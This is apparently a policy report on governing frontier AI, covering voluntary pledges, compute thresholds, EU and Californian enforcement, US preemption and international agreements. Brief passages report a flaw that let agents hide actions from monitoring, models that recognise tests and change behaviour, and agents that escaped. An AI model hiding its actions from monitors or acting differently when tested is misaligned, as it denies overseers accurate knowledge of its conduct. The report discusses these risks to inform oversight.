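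The White House Accord is more like early Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute. Its signatories choose and pay their own auditors, and no insurer or regulator acts on the findings.

### What would settle the question

King and Lenox could measure pollution because a 1986 federal law required plants to report it every year in the same form, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI researchers have no similar data. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, with evidence for each promise and an account of what they changed. For comparison, companies that did not sign would have to answer the same questions. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, so researchers could compare their safety controls with the signatories' before and after its deadlines.

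Someone outside the company also has to check the answers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even a good audit can therefore leave outsiders relying on the company's word that it has fixed the problems. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so auditors would need records of a model's ordinary use as well as its test scores.

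The most informative evidence would come from a company that kept a promise even though doing so badly hurt its business. For example, it might hold back a finished model for months while a rival sold an equivalent one, with no recent accident in the news and no investigation under way. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case so far. OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November, weeks after its planned release, but by then American and European officials were asking the company about its escaped agents.

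## Can binding rules keep pace and be enforced?

Unlike a statute, a voluntary promise lets a company back out when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But critics doubt that statutes work much better, because AI changes faster than legislatures write rules and developers have far more money than the officials who supervise them.

A binding rule can fail because its wording goes out of date, the regulator has too few staff, the penalty is smaller than the gain from a breach, or the legislature weakens or repeals it. Fixing one problem may not fix the others. Hiring more inspectors, for instance, does not help if the law no longer covers the model they want to inspect.

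### When compute stops tracking danger

Legislators want to regulate dangerous models, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so they use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, describes how such rules can be underinclusive (missing conduct that legislators wanted to cover) or overinclusive (covering conduct that they wanted to leave alone).

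Over time, a compute threshold tends to miss dangerous models and cover ordinary ones. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in 27 months. A model with that ability would then fall far below California's threshold of 10^26, though it would be just as dangerous. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold with models that are ordinary for their time. The LawAI article illustrates the combined effect of these trends with a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

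American officials had the same trouble with supercomputers. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Foreign manufacturers soon sold machines that fast, so American companies lost sales and the limit didn't keep the machines from anyone. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, and no limit on single machines could stop them. The government kept this type of limit until 2006, although it had done little to serve its purpose for nearly seven years.

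Raising the limit solved the problem of covering too much, but not of covering too little. The FRONTIER Act would likewise let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

Other rules failed faster. A 1992 American law on home recording covered digital tape recorders in great detail, but its definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. A court therefore found that it did not cover an early MP3 player, and the law was obsolete within six years. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was too broad. It accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Governments may also exploit a gap. After the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", the Soviet Union built a missile that came down before completing a full orbit.

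These examples from the article show how proxies fail, but not how often, because they were chosen for having failed. A law without a proxy also has drawbacks. If California's law covered any "dangerous" model, a small developer would have to guess whether it had to comply.

The article's main remedies are to state a rule's purpose in its text, review it regularly and let agencies update it quickly. The EU has the best means of doing this. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. When deciding whether to apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, the Commission may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This could bring in a small but capable agent, although the Commission describes its thinking about agents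 as preliminary.

California is slower. From 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Federal agencies usually have to consult the public and then wait 30 days before a rule takes effect, though they can skip some of this for good cause. After the chip controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips for China that stayed just within the limits. The Commerce Department banned them a year later, and once it had decided what to do, its rule took effect in less than a week.

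Outdated wording is therefore a serious objection to a threshold that only a legislature can change, but a much weaker one to binding rules in general.

### The AI Office's staff and first requests

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* cites an Associated Press report that the EU had added 38 people across the whole office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

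Whether 36 people are enough depends on how thoroughly they check each model. If a full evaluation took six people three months, the unit could complete 24 a year, provided it did nothing else. That might cover the most important new models, but not every update to them.

The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford University, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the office can hire evaluators. These evaluators can get as much access to a model as the developer's own employees, including access to its weights, and the Commission can make the developer switch off any logs of their work. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's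 contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but narrows the choice of experts, since several of the best testers work for developers.

The office first used its new powers when it sent formal requests for information in August, almost certainly on the 24th. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had already described the requests on 26 August.

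The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. According to Euractiv, it wanted to know:

- how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about copyright. It did not name these developers, which had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In October Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests and that several Chinese companies had received binding ones, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

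The August requests were also binding, though this is less obvious. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For models, however, Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with a request. Euractiv reports that if a company did not reply, the Commission would send another request before imposing a fine.

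A small office can question dozens of companies within weeks of getting its powers, but it has not yet shown that it can check their answers. By 11 October it was reviewing the replies and had not established any breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Checking matters because, according to the open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used.

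### What a breach costs

A fine deters a calculating company only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The table shows the expected penalty for two developers, assuming each has a 5 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine.

| | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $1 million (0.002% of revenue) |
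| Expected fine in California | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| EU maximum | €15 million (just over 3% of revenue) | $1.5 billion (3% of revenue) |
| Expected fine in the EU | €750,000 | $75 million |

Suppose the larger developer could save $20 million by skipping a safety programme. The EU's expected fine would deter it, even if the chance of paying fell to 1.4 per cent. California's maximum fine for one violation is smaller than the saving, so it would not deter the developer even if the state caught every breach.

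The California cap applies to each violation, so total fines could exceed it. A developer that released 30 models without the required reports might face $30 million in fines. But a developer that skipped one programme could argue that it had committed only one violation. SB 53 has no daily penalty like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The EU figures are also maximums, and regulators rarely impose them. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record under EU privacy law, but that was about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue, and the law allowed 4 per cent. If the Commission fined AI developers a quarter of the maximum, the larger developer's expected fine would be just under $19 million, no longer enough to deter the $20 million breach.

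Fines are only part of what a company can lose, however. If the larger developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, an order to withdraw its models would cost it over $800 million a month in sales. Bad publicity could also drive customers away, and SB 53 relies heavily on that threat, but it works only if someone discovers the violation. Better detection may therefore deter violations as much as a larger fine would. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on a developer's model.

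Legislators could easily correct the size of the penalty by tying it to revenue, as the EU has done. The obstacle is political, since California and New York both cut their maximum penalties before their laws took effect.

### What the EU delayed, and what it kept

Legislators can also weaken a law after passing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a law that amends several others at once, to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). The omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties it postponed would have begun.

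| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
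| Ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay to the AI Act therefore did not affect the duties that matter most for severe risks, though news reports about it can easily give the opposite impression. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the EU did not withdraw any duty already in force. The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole authority over AI systems whose provider made the underlying model.

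The model rules give developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This gap is older than the retreat, though it looks like part of it. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) described the grace period three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

The high-risk duties may have been easier to postpone because they affect many European companies, and the technical standards that explain them were not ready. The duties on the most advanced models fall on a few developers, most of them foreign, which made those duties politically easier for Europe to keep. American pressure could change this.

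The omnibus also weakens the argument that legislation is always slow. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act but only eight months to amend it. A legislature that can postpone duties this quickly could update a definition just as quickly if enough members wanted to.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has so far resulted mostly in documents. Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law in December 2025 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it withdrew a promise to pause that was in the voluntary policy but not in the framework California enforces. Any developer can likewise put modest promises in the binding framework and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

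The first public dispute over the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high risk for hacking, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but denied breaking the law.

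Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about a company's voluntary policy. Now California's attorney general can sue the company. But the case would depend on a sentence that OpenAI wrote, and a developer that expects such cases has a reason to word its policies vaguely. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

SB 53's record on incidents is even harder to judge, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymized summary of them is not due until January 2027. The law has given outsiders something to hold developers to, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made a model safer.

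### Are the rules too slow and too expensive?

According to Arab48, Virkkunen argues that the AI Act can keep pace because it covers a model's whole life cycle. That is hard to reconcile with another Commission official's view that the rules do not apply while a developer is testing a model. Still, the office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers.

Punishing a company takes much longer. Under another EU technology law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If a case against an AI developer began in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in January 2029, when the models involved would probably be obsolete. Under the new procedures, a developer must have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file. These steps contribute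 to such delays but also protect companies from mistakes.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds a prima facie breach, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The American suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can use such a power quickly and on little evidence. The criticism that law is too slow therefore applies to fines and new statutes, but not to emergency orders.

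Evidence on costs is poor. A trade association says the United States would save $600 billion by overriding state AI laws, but most of that figure comes from its assumption about faster adoption. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. That estimate covers rules the EU has now postponed and is of little use for estimating costs for frontier models.

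As a rough illustration, if compliance took 40 people at $400,000 each, a developer would pay $16 million a year. That is 0.03 per cent of $50 billion in revenue but 3.2 per cent of $500 million. A company just above California's revenue threshold could therefore have good reason to complain, while the cost would be negligible for the largest developers. The safety measures themselves may cost much more than the paperwork. OpenAI, for example, estimates that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power for the work it covers, though the company adopted the monitoring voluntarily.

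Experience with privacy law suggests that binding rules could burden smaller companies. Rebecca Janssen and others found in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. That law applies to almost every app developer, whereas the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply to a handful of companies. The EU's basic duties on general-purpose models are more comparable because they apply regardless of a company's revenue.

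Users can also lose access to new products. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its main concern was privacy law. SB 53 has had no comparable effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept releasing frontier models in 2026. This is evidence against the strongest warnings about SB 53, but the law mostly requires large developers to produce documents they were already writing, so stricter rules could still have a larger effect on releases.

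### Results to watch for

California's first summary of incidents will be an early test of whether the reporting duty works. The duty is working if the summary includes several incidents that the public had never heard of. If it lists none for 2026, either developers failed to report or the definition of an incident was too narrow to cover attacks that made international news.

In Europe, a completed evaluation would be better evidence of the AI Office's capacity than another round of questions. Critics who say the office cannot do its job would have to reconsider if its testers found a serious danger that a developer had missed or left out of its reports, and the developer fixed it before anyone was hurt. If the end of 2027 comes and the office is still exchanging letters about the summer of 2026, the critics will have been right about its capacity. A final fine should also be larger than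 what the company saved by not complying, and the Commission could publish its estimate of that saving.

Compute thresholds should be judged by how long a dangerous model below the threshold stays outside the rules. The European Commission should be able to designate such a model within months, but California would need a new law. Comparing how long each takes to cover the same model could show whether the EU's flexibility makes a difference in practice.

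Researchers could settle much of the argument about compliance costs if developers reported how many staff hours they spend on each law and how many days it delays each release. These reports should list separately the safety work a company would have done anyway. Otherwise, supporters will understate the law's cost by calling all safety work ordinary good practice, and opponents will overstate it by attributing every safety test to the law.

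## Can one government act alone, and would states keep an agreement?

Even a well-enforced law applies only within the country or state that passed it. Developers may withdraw their products from places with strict rules, and rivals elsewhere may carry on as before. Americans already argue about this within the United States, where any state can pass an AI law and Congress can override all the state laws.

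### The American fight over state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's version, part of President Trump's budget bill, would have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removing it (Senate Press Gallery, 2025), so Ted Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, also voted to drop it.

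Preemption had more support than the 99-1 vote suggests. The moratorium would have discouraged state laws without setting any federal rules to replace them. Maria Cantwell co-sponsored the amendment to remove it but still wanted a national framework, according to her statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

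House leaders then tried to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill. The attempt failed because the moratorium lacked Senate support and prominent Republican governors opposed it, according to Alan Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws.

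On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. It also claims that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models or regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The order gives federal officials several tasks:

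- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The FTC explains when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.
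- The president's advisers draft a preemption bill, which must leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

None of these steps repeals a state law. A valid federal statute or regulation can override one, but an executive order cannot by itself. Butler also doubted that the Justice Department could sue over state laws on its own, and expected it to join companies' cases instead.

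Federal pressure can work without a legal victory, however. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices, which EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change. In Utah, a White House letter called Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, Broadband Breakfast reports.

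The order gave the FTC 90 days, as Moriarty (2026) notes, but the commission published its proposed statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. The commission argues that a company deceives consumers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological reasons. It claims that a state law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

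The law firm Steptoe describes the statement as guidance, not a rule. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the First Amendment bars officials from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute, so the FTC would have to persuade a judge. Even if it succeeded, its theory would barely affect the state laws on severe risks. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, but does not regulate how their models answer.

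Only Congress can settle the matter, and its proposals have become steadily narrower.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | What states could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate budget bill, 2025 | AI regulation in general, through the loss of funding | 10 years | Any law, if the state gave up the money |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | 3 years | General laws and rules on how people use AI |
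| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No expiry date | General laws, rules for users, protections for children, rules on state purchasing |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws that protect the public less than the federal one | Unclear until the full text appears | Stricter laws |

The June draft would have displaced more than the frontier safety laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would also displace a California law on training data and parts of another on watermarks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive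 pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026), so opposition to preemption in the states does not follow party lines.

The July bill was narrower than the draft but had no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also objected that state laws would lose their force at once, while the market of licensed verifiers meant to replace them would take years to set up.

### How much does a patchwork cost?

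The trade association that Matt Schruers heads counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Keith reports that at the December debate on preemption, Schruers gave the example of hard-to-reconcile laws that require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. If one state requires what another bans, a company has to build separate versions or leave one of the states.

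The frontier safety laws do not conflict in this way. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours complies with both. Bullock finds the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. The laws also place little burden on start-ups, a concern the executive order emphasises, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

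The differences could grow. Democrats took full control of six more states in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If ten states each required an audit by an auditor they chose, a developer might face ten audits of the same model.

A better argument for federal law is that states are less able to regulate AI developers effectively. Illinois requires yearly audits, but Bullock notes that its statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors may therefore compete for clients by being lenient. He also describes xAI's framework under California's law as so general that it reveals little, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. The federal Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complex regulations and could set minimum standards. Severe risks also involve national security, which states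 cannot manage.

Supporters of federal law add that Californian legislators should not make policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. American courts allow many state laws that affect people in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there.

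Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing comparable, so preemption could leave no rules at all. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments Congress can copy. The June draft supports his view, since some of its transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53.

Both sides might accept a direct exchange in which federal duties replace state laws on catastrophic risk and cover the same subjects. Bullock would consider this very reasonable, because the public would keep the protection and developers would deal with one authority. He opposed the June draft because it displaced much more state law than it replaced with federal duties. Floor preemption protects the states better but gives industry less of the uniformity it wants. It also needs a way to compare laws. Suppose federal law required a yearly audit and incident reports within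 72 hours, while a state required an audit every six months but allowed 15 days for reports. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

### When a large market sets the rule

A government that regulates a large market may change what companies do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls this the Brussels effect because the EU does it most often. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argues that it requires a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, strict standards, customers who cannot easily move, and a product that is costly to make in separate versions.

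Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. If a developer tests a model's hacking skills for the EU and finds a dangerous flaw, it will probably fix the flaw for everyone, because training a second model would cost far more. But it can easily switch off a chatbot or delay a new feature in one country.

That choice depends partly on market size. If a country's testing rule costs a developer $10 million a year and the developer earns $200 million in profit there, the developer has a good reason to stay. If it earns only $6 million, it will save money by leaving. A small country therefore risks losing the product if it acts alone rather than adopting the same rule as a larger neighbour.

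There is some evidence that developers adjust when one jurisdiction acts. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The service returned after OpenAI added an age check and clearer information about privacy. Days earlier, OpenAI had also given users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training, though it may have planned that anyway. The EU's code of practice is more relevant to severe risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it although the US federal government required nothing similar.

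The evidence against acting alone is mostly about delayed releases. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after talks with privacy regulators. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and later refused to sign the EU's code of practice, though it remained subject to the AI Act. These delays concerned privacy. There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a model out of Europe because of the Act's duties on severe risks, which only became enforceable in August 2026.

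Rules can also spread by imitation, without market pressure. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, which helped legislators who lacked the time or expertise to write their own.

One government can do a great deal alone if it governs the country where the developers work, which for frontier models usually means the United States or China. The governments of foreign customers have much less leverage. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted only foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, a result Australia could not have achieved.

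### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

The United States has the most power to act alone, but it also has the most reason to fear falling behind. Executive Order 14365 describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned that a patchwork of state laws could make the country fall behind China.

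Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that the American lead was only three to eight months in mid-2026. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

The effect of a safety rule on that lead depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and the government reviews each model for 30 days before release. If the developers keep working during the review, the public gets every model a month later, and the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. A rule that slowed development itself by 10 per cent would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. A duty to publish a safety framework or report an accident would hardly affect the lead.

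The five-year figure assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but a slower leader may also slow its followers, who learn from its published research and can train on its models' answers. Some safety rules also protect the lead. A Chinese developer that stole an American model's weights would catch up in a day, and both the EU and California require large developers to address the risk of such theft.

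The race argument is therefore a reasonable objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak objection to incident reports, security rules or short tests. The US government has also approved sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, so it cannot easily claim that a little more paperwork would make the country lose the race.

Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge University report, rejects the idea that one country's progress must be another's loss and argues that this view threatens innovation and international stability. It recommends that countries begin cooperating in fields such as agriculture and education, where security concerns are smallest. Such cooperation could build trust, but it would not show whether rivals would accept limits on their most capable models.

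The short lead also limits what one government can achieve by being careful. If an American developer withholds a model because it is too good at hacking, a freely downloadable model may have the same skill within a year. Companies can use those months to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because governments need years to stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. A government that wants a longer delay needs the other country with leading developers to hold back too.

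### Which subjects need an international agreement

International negotiations are slow, so governments have to choose what to negotiate about. Claire Dennis and others compared nine areas of AI policy in *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, published in November 2024. They looked for four reasons to act internationally:

- **Harm that crosses borders.** A hacking tool built in one country can damage hospitals in another.
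- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies may move their work to the country with the weakest rules.
- **Uneven capacity.** Many governments have nobody who can test a frontier model.
- **Interoperability.** Products and records are more useful if they work across countries, as a label on AI-generated images does when every social network can read it.

Dennis and her colleagues found strong benefits in oversight of companies that provide computing power, labels that show where content came from, model tests, incident monitoring, and risk management methods. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, records of where training data came from, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

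Chips are in the second group even though many proposals rely on them, possibly because a few countries control the production of advanced chips and can restrict exports without other countries' agreement. Bias's place in the group is easier to explain, because societies disagree about what counts as fair treatment and much of the harm stays within one country.

The study is useful for choosing an agenda. It mostly supports the modest work that governments have already begun, such as joint tests and warnings about incidents. But its four factors concern why states would want an agreement, not whether they would keep one when they could gain by cheating.

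### Why a group of states might stop at four

Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* studies this problem for pollution. Countries are better off if they all cut pollution, but each is better off still if only the others do. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and members can withdraw, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers to stay, given how the others would react if it left.

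A simple version of his model, with invented figures, shows how this could work for AI. Ten identical states each decide whether to restrain their developers. Restraint costs a state 3.5, because its companies earn less and its army gets new systems later. It also gives each of the ten states, including the one that pays, a benefit of 1 in greater safety. If *k* states restrain their developers, each of them ends up with

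*k* − 3.5,

while each of the others gets *k* and pays nothing.

| States that restrain their developers | Gain for each of them | Gain for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

A state that restrained its developers alone would lose 2.5, so none does. Each state in a group of three would still lose 0.5, but each state in a group of four would gain 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining their developers to avoid that loss, and the state that left would gain nothing. Each of the four therefore stays.

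A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 by staying outside and would get only 1.5 as a member. The agreement therefore stops at four members, even though all ten states would gain 6.5 each if everybody took part. An agreement of all ten would also lose members, because a state that left would get 9 instead of 6.5, and the other nine would still be better off continuing the agreement than abandoning it.

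The size of the group depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten states would have to take part before any of them gained, and an agreement of all ten would hold, but each would gain only 0.5. If restraint cost 1.5, two states would be enough to start, and the rest would stay outside, although each state would gain 8.5 if all ten cooperated. In this model, full cooperation is stable only when it achieves little. Barrett (1998) proves in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation by themselves, but finds that the limit ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200, depending on the problem.

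The model makes several assumptions that matter for AI:

- All the states are alike. In reality the United States and China have most of the leading developers.
- A state restrains its developers completely or not at all, and each state's restraint adds the same benefit.
- Everyone can see who is complying, and members can stop as soon as another member does.
- States decide once, without payments or penalties.
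- A state gains no special advantage from being the only one that carries on.

Changing the first assumption makes an agreement look more feasible. If restraint by each of two leading states were worth 2 to every country, the two would each gain 0.5 from an agreement between themselves (2 + 2 − 3.5), even if the other eight did not join. This is one reason to take the US–China dialogue seriously even though it has produced little.

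Repeated dealings can also help. If ten states renewed their agreement every year, a state that left would gain 2.5 in the first year but lose 6.5 in every later year if the others then abandoned the agreement. However, each of the other nine would lose 5.5 a year by abandoning it, so a state considering leaving might not believe they would. A trade penalty worth more than 2.5 would keep all ten in if members were willing to impose it.

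States will keep some agreements without a penalty for breaking them. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on Barrett's later work summarise his view that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily but coordinate fairly easily. In coordination, each state wants to do what the others do, as drivers want to use the same side of the road. A common form for reporting AI incidents needs only coordination, since a government that used a different form would only make its own work harder. A limit on training would be much harder to maintain without a penalty.

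The two most doubtful assumptions are that everyone can see who is complying and that a state gains no special advantage by continuing alone. Suppose one of the two leading states secretly kept training. It would get 2 from the other's restraint and give up nothing, compared with the 0.5 it would get by complying. It would be even more tempted to cheat if it also gained a military lead. An agreement between rivals would hold only if each could quickly detect the other's cheating.

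### What inspectors could and could not see

Checking is easiest for physical things and hardest for ideas.

| What an agreement might limit | What an outsider could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' sales, and random counts against a register | Smuggled chips, or chips made in an undeclared factory |
| Data centres | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, often by satellite | What the computers inside are doing, and smaller sites |
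| Training runs | Records of chip use, if the owner cooperates | Whether the chips are training a model or answering users, and runs split across many sites |
| Algorithms | Published research and reports from whistleblowers | Almost everything else |

Chips are a good place to start because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control group, monitors goods that each have between six and 59 manufacturers. But counting the chips a factory sells does not show where they end up. American officials spent months investigating suspected smuggling by one company, Megaspeed.

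Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit for checking what chips are doing, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects commercial and military secrets. But this also makes a busy chip weak evidence of undeclared training, since it could be serving ordinary customers.

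Better algorithms cause a different difficulty, because they let the same number of chips do more. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a state that keeps to a limit of 100,000 chips can do after two years what would have taken 800,000 at the start. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limits regularly. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for member states to review the compute threshold at least once a year, and cite other researchers who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. With the computation needed halving every eight months, a threshold left unchanged for a year would permit models that would have needed almost three times as much computation when it was set.

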